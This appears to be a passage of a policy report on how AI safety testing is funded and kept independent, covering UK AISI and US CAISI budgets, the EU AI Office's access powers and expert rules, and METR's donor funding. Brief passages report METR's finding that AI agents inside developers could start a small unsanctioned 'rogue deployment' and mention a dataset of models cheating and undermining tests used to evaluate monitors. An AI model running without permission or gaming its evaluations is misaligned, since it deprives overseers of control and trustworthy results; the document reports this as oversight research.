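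Nobody has publicly settled who is liable for the damage. OpenAI's contract excerpts cover publication and confidentiality but contain no terms on accidents. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action, and none of them answered. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident reports with outside testers. Anthropic approached METR about an independent review and offered it all the transcripts. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described that review as a plan.

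Irregular doesn't seem to have suffered commercially. Before Google's disclosure, Nevo told Globes that the firm had lost no clients and was discussing closer partnerships with them. The talks about a $1.5 billion valuation became public the week after the disclosure. Clients may have decided that the mistake was easy to correct, and Lahav says his firm fixed it within a day. Clients may also have had few other firms to turn to. In that case, Irregular has more bargaining power than its short list of customers suggests. That would make it easier to report bad news about a model, but it would also weaken the penalty for careless work.

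## The view that governments should pay: the UK and US institutes

Irregular could lose much of its testing income if one large developer stopped hiring it. UK AISI and CAISI don't have that problem, because Parliament and Congress approve their budgets and no developer is a customer. A report that embarrasses a developer may still annoy a minister.

Supporters of public funding also argue that safety testing is a public good, meaning that one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can withhold it from people who haven't paid. Suppose a test shows that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and the developer fixes the model. Everyone is safer, including people who have never heard of the test. The developer will probably spend too little on such tests because it will consider the harm an attack would do to the company, which is far less than the harm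 to the public. Donors may also give too little, since each can rely on the others to pay. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes how the US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, while AI companies largely police themselves.

Some tests also require classified information. For example, testers need it to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work, and few private evaluators have staff with the necessary clearance. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups want such weapons and what has held them back, which helps testers decide which kinds of help from a model would matter most. A public institute can bring people with this knowledge together with testers, and it can tell ministers about results that are too dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't check a secret test, so they have to trust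 the government much as they would otherwise have to trust the developer.

People who agree on little else want more public money for testing. In April 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organisations asked Congress to increase funding for CAISI and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The signatories included AI safety groups, universities and the business software company Workday. ARI (2026) called NIST "trusted and impartial" and argued that federal AI rules would need the test methods and standards NIST develops.

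CAISI's main advocate in the House of Representatives is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI. He told a hearing in January that CAISI's evaluations were essential to the "regulatory toolbox" of the agencies that oversee each industry, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. OpenAI has also asked for more money for CAISI. It stands to gain because taxpayer-funded testing costs developers little, and it evidently doesn't see a larger institute as much of a threat.

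### Britain's budget

In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which it turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. The £100 million was start-up money, so it isn't comparable with the later annual budgets. The institute, now called AISI, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

DSIT gave AISI £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year (DSIT, 2025). In June 2025, the government promised AISI another £240 million in its Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years at once. In October, DSIT allocated that sum over the four years to 2029/30, at £60 million a year. According to a footnote, the money is "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025).

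AISI's new annual budget of £60 million is 9% less than its original 2025/26 allocation of £66 million. The actual cut is larger, because AISI's allocation had increased by the end of that year. DSIT's budget memorandum of May 2026 puts the cut from the final 2025/26 budget at £9 million, or 13% (DSIT, 2026), which implies a final budget of about £69 million. Inflation reduces the value of the new budget further, because the annual sum doesn't rise.

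| Financial year | AISI's budget | Value in 2025/26 prices, assuming 2% inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025/26, original | £66m | £66m |
| 2025/26, final | £69m | £69m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m |

On this assumption, AISI's budget in 2029/30 would be worth 16% less than its original 2025/26 allocation and 20% less than its final 2025/26 budget. With inflation at 3%, the figures would be 19% and 23%.

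It's hard to see how AISI can maintain current operations on a shrinking budget. Perhaps the 2025/26 budget included one-off costs, but DSIT says only that the fall is in line with the Spending Review. DSIT wasn't short of research money overall. Its planned R&D spending rose by 3.5% in 2026/27, and the budget of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, will grow from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30.

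By May 2026, DSIT had not added to AISI's £60 million, and the Treasury had given the department no new money since the Spending Review. DSIT can move funds between programmes during the year, so AISI could still end 2026/27 with more or less money than planned. In November, the Associated Press described CAISI's $10 million as about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies an AISI budget of about $80 million, or roughly £60 million.

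DSIT's tables list AISI on a single line, without separating staff, computing, grants and tests. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute's work as research and infrastructure for understanding advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce its risks. AISI also gives some money to other evaluators, including METR. The £60 million probably doesn't cover all of AISI's computing, because the government pays separately for shared national supercomputers, whose capacity it plans to expand twentyfold.

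The worked budget for a single pre-release test, which uses invented staff and task costs, came to $690,000, or almost $1.9 million with the higher token cap. If AISI did no research and gave no grants, its $80 million a year would pay for about 115 of the cheaper tests or 42 of the more expensive ones. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 14 of the cheaper tests or 5 of the more expensive ones.

### CAISI's budget

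Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Several websites wrongly report $55 million because they misread the text that accompanied the spending bill. That text, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work as a whole, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI.

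NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of CAISI's "existing base of $11 million", for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the target as $28.0 million. The extra $1 million comes from rising costs. NIST first added $0.947 million to its AI budget to cover them and then requested another $16.053 million, for a total increase of $17.0 million.

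NIST doesn't explain in either document why CAISI's base is $11.0 million when the figure in the spending text is $10 million. It may spend a little more on AI than Congress requires. Its AI budget for fiscal 2026 is $56.0 million, $1 million above the minimum, and if NIST gave that extra million to CAISI, both figures would be correct. Rounding could also account for part of the gap.

NIST gives much more detail than DSIT about what its money would buy.

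| Use of the requested $16.1 million increase | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Pay and benefits for new staff | $5.1m |
| Research contracts and other services from outside government | $5.1m |
| Equipment, maintenance and supplies | $2.4m |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | $1.9m |
| Grants | $0.8m |
| Goods and services from other federal bodies | $0.6m |
| Travel, transport and printing | $0.1m |

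The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST would put $11 million of the increase into rapid testing of American and foreign models, including Chinese ones, and $5 million into research and published evaluations. With the extra money, NIST expects CAISI to publish 8 reports on rapid tests of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, NIST expects 4 in 2027 and 5 in 2029.

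### Where Congress stands

CAISI needs both an authorisation and an appropriation from Congress. An authorisation would write the centre into law and set how much Congress may give it, while an appropriation provides the money. CAISI has received appropriations but no authorisation.

In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, which authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte thought this too little and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want to endanger the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

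The $100 million had come up earlier that month in a much larger package. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which also included a plan to override many state AI laws. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, gives the bill's allocation for CAISI as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed whole, so its drafters split it up. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no part of it had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December.

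In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Democratic majority takes over on 3 January 2027. Trahan is rewriting a companion bill on frontier model safety and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More money for CAISI has support in both parties, so the proposal may well survive if the package fails, but the next Congress would need a new bill.

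Congress is considering the appropriation for fiscal 2027 separately. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in May by 32 votes to 28, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* accompanies a Senate version, and the two chambers have to agree on one text. The House version would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than NIST requested and well below the $843.9 million they received in 2026. An increase for CAISI would therefore mean less money for other research. NIST itself plans to cut quantum science by 32% and biotechnology by 35%.

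### Access agreements and tokens

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements to get models before release. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowing it to test major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements. Britain's access began with promises developers made at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. DSIT signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these aren't legally binding.

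A developer can therefore change its mind. Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing this year, according to eWeek. OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra, but AISI did not have enough time to complete all its tests. The institutes have some bargaining power, because a developer's refusal may encourage the government to pass a law. CAISI also has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

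The budgets don't show who pays for the tokens, because AISI has a single budget line for everything and NIST's categories are too broad to separate model use from other services. Developers probably waive the charge for unreleased models, which have no list price, and OpenAI offers free model use to outside assessors in general. In the worked budget, tokens for one test cost $132,000. AISI could afford that many times a year, and even CAISI could afford it for a few models. A government could insist on paying for tokens if it wanted its testers to be less indebted to developers.

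### Political control

A government that pays for testing can also decide what the testing is for. In June 2025, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, which became CAISI, to reflect a shift towards innovation and standards. By this autumn it had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in January that CAISI should focus on standards, but in July he asked for more resources so that it could test models. NIST's budget request includes evaluations to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", an aim that another administration might interpret quite differently.

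CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI. In October, CNA relayed a story by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST.

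In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House arrangement was informal and that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had started asking about the missing reports. Critics worry the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think CAISI might gain influence and money from being closer to the president.

Obernolte would address political interference by giving CAISI a long-term mission in law. He said it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create its own agency, though he thought the institute had kept many of the same functions under both presidents. A law could also require CAISI to publish its findings, but a president could still choose its leaders.

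Britain's experience is more encouraging. AISI also dropped "safety" from its name, but it has continued to publish, including findings about Astra that were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. Political control doesn't always silence an institute, but it seems to have done so in the United States, or at least nobody has publicly offered a better explanation. CAISI is failing by NIST's own measure, the number of reports published. An extra $16 million wouldn't help the public much if CAISI didn't publish the additional reports.

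### Budgets and pay

Public money can also arrive late. Congress released the spending text for fiscal 2026 in January, three months after the fiscal year began. NIST's AI programme as a whole received $51.0 million in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, then planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026. Uneven spending makes it hard to hire people or start tests that take years to build.

Britain avoids this by setting budgets for several years. But the government fixed AISI's budget in 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in and the Irregular incidents. A commercial firm could respond to the extra demand by taking on more paid work, whereas AISI has to persuade DSIT or the Treasury to give it more money.

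Pay is a problem even in good years. Kratsios told the House in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies. Of the 34 posts in NIST's plan, 21 have a salary of $143,913, and the highest salary is $169,279. Kratsios suggests that experts could join for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service. That would probably help recruitment, but a tester who expects to return to a developer might not want to offend one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors wait before joining a developer, which would reduce that risk but make the job less attractive.

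The government could afford higher salaries. Doubling the pay for all 34 posts would add $4.9 million a year, about 5% of the budget that Obernolte wants. Changing the rules on government pay and hiring would be harder. Obernolte also proposed removing a limit on the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI could hire, but he withdrew that amendment because the right number wasn't clear.

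### A ministry that also promotes the industry

AISI and CAISI both belong to departments that want their countries' AI companies to succeed. DSIT's Spending Review settlement included £240 million for AISI and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to "support the emergence of national AI champions". For 2026/27, DSIT has set aside £49.8 million for Sovereign AI investments, not far below AISI's budget, and it plans to buy shares in AI start-ups. Its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI combine safety research with plans to use the companies' products more widely in Britain. In the United States, NIST justifies the increase for CAISI by promising "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors.

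An official in such a department might hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt a company the department wants to help. The institute might also be more eager to test foreign rivals than domestic firms.

Defenders can point to NIST's long record of setting standards for American industries without losing their trust. They can also argue that a country needs credible tests to sell its AI abroad, so promoting the industry and testing it honestly may go together. AISI's findings on Astra give this some support, but OpenAI is an American company, and it would be harder for AISI to report a serious danger in a model from a British start-up that DSIT partly owned.

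Governments have separated these roles before. In 1974, the US Congress passed a law to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and create a separate regulator. Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, so the conflict is less severe, but it would worsen if either gained the power to block a release. A separate agency would still need an annual budget from the same government, but it would no longer share a minister with the people who invest in AI companies.

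### Canada, Japan and Singapore

Other countries have organised public testing differently.

| Country | Start | Where the institute sits | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation ministry, with much of the research done through outside bodies | C$50 million over five years |
| Japan | February 2024 | The government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, with several ministries involved | Public funds through the agency |
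| Singapore | May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre, announced in 2022 |

Canada's institute gets C$10 million a year, somewhat less than CAISI's $10 million. Much of that funds research, which leaves even less for testing new models. The institute is part of the innovation ministry, which raises the same conflict as in Britain. Singapore's institute has more distance from government because it is based in a university, but one of its two public funders also promotes the country's digital industry.

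None of the three started with a legal right to test unreleased models. Japan's institute has concentrated on guidance for evaluators, and Singapore's has led joint tests of how models behave in different languages. This work can usually be done with released models, so it costs less and requires less voluntary help from developers.

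## The EU AI Office: public testing with a legal right of access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to test it, and Article 101 allows it to fine a developer that doesn't cooperate. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

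The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, about a thousand times the cost of the test in the worked budget. Britain has no comparable penalty, so Anthropic could legally withhold its latest Claude model from AISI.

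The Commission also chooses the experts and pays them from public funds, which avoids the main problem with auditee-pays.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act mentions access only through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission set out the details in an implementing regulation, a binding set of rules for applying the Act. It published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), is dated 20 July and entered into force on 10 August.

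Under the adopted rules, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and permission to inspect and change the system during a test. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Each request must fit the purpose of the evaluation, specify what the developer must provide, and set a deadline. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and capacity, so a developer can't satisfy a request with a connection too slow to use.

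Another provision allows the Commission to make a developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. The Commission intends to keep the tests it is commissioning private, and a developer that could read them in its logs might train its next model to pass. Uuk (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's comments on the draft, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports this power because a developer could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour. The draft would have required developers to "disable and remove" such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, but the adopted text mentions only disabling it.

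However, if the Commission's experts made a mistake like Irregular's while logging was off, the developer would have no records from which to discover it. The experts would need to keep complete records themselves.

The regulation contains no rule on who pays for the tokens. The Commission can set conditions for access, so it might insist on free use, but a developer could argue that the law requires access, not free access. At the worked budget's token cost, the bill for testing a few models a year would be small for the Commission, but the higher token cap would make it ten times as large. The Commission could avoid the developer's charges by running the weights on its own computers, but it would then have to pay for processors and guard the weights against theft.

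It's also unclear how far the powers extend to unreleased models. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the regulation allows it to keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if the developer appears to have broken the law. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could use that exclusion to contest a request for an early version. This matters because accidents can happen long before release, as Apollo Research argued after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer might also avoid a request by not offering the model in the EU.

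The regulation also sets no minimum length for a test. Uuk had asked for longer evaluations of the most capable models, and for explicit access to versions without safeguards as well as the versions users get. The adopted text mentions neither, although a request for the same access as employees would probably cover a version without safeguards. The Commission can set its own timetable, so it should be able to avoid a test as short as the three days Apollo had for Astra.

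### The first use of the powers

On 29 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

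These requests are legally binding, and a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. They are also much cheaper than testing a model. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92.

Campaigners want the AI Office to act quickly. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". SaferAI was one of the organisations behind a letter urging the Commission to use its powers with confidence. It is also a partner in one of the AI Office's testing contracts, so it could gain work from more active enforcement, though it has argued for stricter oversight on safety grounds.

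The US government is pushing in the other direction. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers whose models the AI Office would want to test are American, so the Commission might hesitate to demand a model's weights or impose a large fine if it feared tariffs in return.

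### Staff and outside contractors

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, and the Commission doesn't seem to publish a separate testing budget comparable to AISI's. The office is still building up its staff. In July 2026, the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for the enforcement team and estimated about 40 openings over 2027 for contract agents, who are not permanent officials. That is slightly more than the 34 posts NIST wants to add at CAISI. Both plans depend on budgets that politicians had yet to approve, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop its recruitment.

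The clearest figure for testing comes from a 2025 tender for outside help, which the EU AI Act Newsletter values at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Bidders had until 25 August 2025 to apply.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
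| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80m |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2.00m |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.80m |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.20m |
| 5 | Wider social risks, such as discrimination | €1.20m |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing agents | €1.08m |
| Total | | €9.08m |

Only part of this money will pay for tests. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors for the first five lots will hold workshops on how a disaster might happen, set danger thresholds, build private tests, adapt public ones and brief officials on new developments. They must also be available for red-teaming and for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps someone carry out a dangerous task.

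A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the work will last three years, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its subcontractors include EquiStamp, which builds and runs evaluations. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice for developers, won the work on wider social risks. METR and Epoch AI have contracts for work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

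If all six lots run for three years, the tender provides about €3 million a year, or roughly $3.5 million at $1.15 to the euro. AISI's annual budget is more than 20 times as large, and CAISI's is almost three times as large. Even if the contractors spent all of it on testing models, $3.5 million would pay for only five of the cheaper tests in the worked budget, or one of the more expensive ones. The AI Office's own staff add to that capacity. The EU has given its testers much stronger legal powers than Britain has given its own, but it spends far less on outside contractors than Britain spends on its institute.

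The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists that supports the AI Office, and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to test a model. It can also recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, or hire them through a tender.

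### Which experts count as independent

Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It also has to consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over "at least the 12 months prior" to the evaluation. A developer may object to the choice of expert but has no veto. The Commission can end the appointment in response to an objection only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

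Uuk thought the similar criteria in the March draft were too narrow. They referred to contracts but not specifically to research funding, computing access, seats on advisory boards or other ways an expert might depend on a developer. He compared them with the rules at the European Medicines Agency and the European Food Safety Authority, two agencies that also rely on outside experts to judge products whose makers may have paid those experts in the past.

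| | Experts testing AI models | Medicines agency | Food safety authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period examined | At least 12 months for contracts | Three years for jobs in the industry | Five years |
| Ties that count | Contracts; shared owners, managers, staff or resources | Jobs, consultancy and advisory roles, even without pay or a formal contract | Jobs, investments, consultancy, advisory roles, research funding, patents and other interests |
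| What follows | The Commission takes the ties into account | The agency restricts the expert's role | The expert must declare the interests |

The gap in the AI rules is probably narrower than the comparison suggests. A developer that funds research or gives away a large amount of computing power usually signs an agreement with the recipient, and the Commission could treat that agreement as a contract. Free tokens might also count as shared resources. The rules are more likely to miss informal ties, such as unpaid advice to a developer, or money that reaches an evaluator through another organisation.

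A bigger weakness is that the Commission must consider the listed ties but doesn't have to reject experts who have them. It could appoint someone who had worked for OpenAI six months earlier if it still judged the person independent. The regulation also doesn't stop an expert from joining a developer soon after testing its model. Uuk wanted a 12-month ban on such moves.

Strict rules about ties to developers could leave the Commission with few experts. SecureBio, for instance, tested Astra for OpenAI, and METR works with Anthropic. If any agreement with a developer in the past year disqualified an evaluator, the Commission might be unable to use some contractors it has just hired. People who have never worked with a developer are easier to find, but fewer of them know how to get the best performance out of a frontier model.

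Uuk accepts this problem and proposes a transition. Until 2 August 2028, people could move straight from a developer to testing for the Commission, with no restrictions for past ties. After that, a conflict of interest involving any developer in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. The Commission would consider ties between 12 and 36 months old only if they were with the developer whose model it was testing. Current ties would be forbidden from the start, and experts would have to publish three years of interests.

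This proposal would be looser than the adopted regulation for the first two years. An engineer who left Google in June could test a Google model in July. The adopted rules at least require the Commission to consider the recent job. A safer compromise would let former employees test other developers' models immediately but make them wait before testing their former employer's.

The final regulation addresses some of the criticism. Experts must now declare their interests, which Uuk had noted the draft did not require. The Commission may also end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on an expert's independence, though Uuk wanted this to be mandatory.

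The Commission did not adopt his proposal to require it to publish a summary of each evaluation's findings. The public could therefore pay for a test and never learn the result, as has happened with some of CAISI's work. Some details of a bioweapons test should stay secret, but a summary could still reveal which model the experts tested, for how long, and whether they found a serious problem.

### The Code of Practice and evaluators chosen by developers

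The AI Office will never test every model itself, so most outside testing in the EU will still depend on evaluators that developers choose. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. Under the Code, developers of models that could cause large-scale harm are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests. There are exceptions, including one for developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Because there are few such evaluators, this exception could excuse developers from much of the outside testing.

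The code also asks developers to give some independent evaluators free access to these models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. An evaluator that can't afford tokens could still test them. But the developer decides which applicants are suitable, so an evaluator that relies on free access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators, and Meta has signed none of it. The Commission can still demand access to Meta's models under Article 92, because that power comes from the Act, not the code.

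The AI Office has been trying to decide what "independent" should mean for evaluators that developers hire. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, to help the AI Office write requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published the results. The implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted on 20 July, doesn't settle the question because it covers only experts the Commission appoints.

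The call favoured applicants with experience of evaluating models or a record of influential work on AI governance. Members of the AI Office's existing network of evaluators with a focus on the subject could submit a shorter application. These people know the work best, but some of them probably earn fees from developers and would be bound by the new requirements. They might accept a duty to disclose those fees more readily than a ban on taking them.

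The network had already tried peer review as another way of checking outside evaluations. Its members reviewed one another's work at a workshop in spring 2025, according to *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Peer review could expose a test that was too easy or a conclusion that went too far, no matter who had paid for the evaluation. But reviewers need to see how the evaluator ran the test, which Bertuzzi notes might add to developers' concerns about confidentiality.

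The August requests for information could also show the AI Office what developers pay evaluators. OpenAI's confidentiality terms prevent some evaluators from revealing what it pays them, but a private contract can't excuse a developer from answering a lawful request. If the AI Office asks about payment, it could compare fees across developers and see which evaluators depend on a single customer. The public might still not see the figures, since the Commission has to protect business secrets.

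## The view that evaluators should live on donations

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't sell to developers or depend on a minister for its budget. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she would be more effective outside the company. She founded METR, which is now the best-known evaluator that refuses developers' money.

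In *Why donate?*, METR says it relies on independent donors because this helps keep its research accurate and lets it pursue the work it considers most promising. Donor funding helps with accuracy because no fee depends on whether METR's report is mild or harsh. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

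METR's choice of projects supports the other reason. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who overestimated how much AI tools helped them. AI developers sell those tools, so they had no obvious reason to commission the study. METR then began a larger trial with about 40 programmers, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

METR also decided to assess whole companies instead of single models, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A developer paying for a test of its own model would have little reason to pay for an assessment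 of its competitors.

Donations also let METR share its work for free. It has published a dataset of models cheating and otherwise undermining tests, which UK AISI has used to check how well monitors detect such behaviour. At least one government unit uses METR's free software for running evaluations, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). A firm that sells test environments would have more reason to keep such data and software private.

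### METR's income

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, the conference organisation. In October 2024 the project raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint programme of METR and the think tank RAND, with about $17 million of it for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The group includes the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. That year it also funded a school meals charity and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation, so these donors weren't AI specialists. Canary aims to make rigorous pre-release testing possible for any new AI system by 2027, according to the Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024).

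METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, which made up 99.7% of its revenue, and earned nothing from services, according to its tax filing on ProPublica (*Model Evaluation And Threat Research*). It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries, and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending.

Fundraising has since gone much better than METR seems to have expected. In November 2025 it told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is more than five times its contributions for 2024, though the commitments are promises that donors may pay over several years. It is also slightly less than UK AISI's budget for a single year.

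METR names many of its supporters.

| Type | Supporters METR names |
| --- | --- |
| Foundations | Sijbrandij Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Packard Foundation, LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, Astralis Foundation, Expa.org |
| Organisations that pool or direct other people's gifts | The Audacious Project, Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
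| Individuals | People from the trading firm Jane Street; David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman |
| Public bodies | UK AISI; European AI Office, through a contract |

METR doesn't list amounts beside these names, so readers can't tell whether its largest donor provides a tenth of its income or half. The European contract pays METR for technical help with assessing loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Neither public body trains frontier models, so accepting their money is consistent with METR's reasons for refusing developers' money. But their funding might make METR slower to criticise how UK AISI or the AI Office tests models.

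### Stricter rules on who may give

METR used to accept some money from people who worked for developers. In the fundraising appeal in which Barnes described the competition for staff, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that limit, METR could have taken almost $6.8 million of its 2024 contributions from people who may have owned shares in the companies it was testing.

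METR now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" rule out gifts through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Many wealthy people give this way, and an OpenAI engineer could otherwise have used such an account to send METR money.

The stricter rule could be expensive. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pseudonymous newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates, from reported ownership stakes, that the pledges could total $37.8 billion. METR can't accept any of this money from co-founders who still work at Anthropic.

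The rule also has gaps, at least as METR words it for donors. It doesn't mention former employees, who may have kept their shares after leaving, or employees who give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. Those employees haven't directed the money there, but some of METR's funding still comes from people with a stake in a developer.

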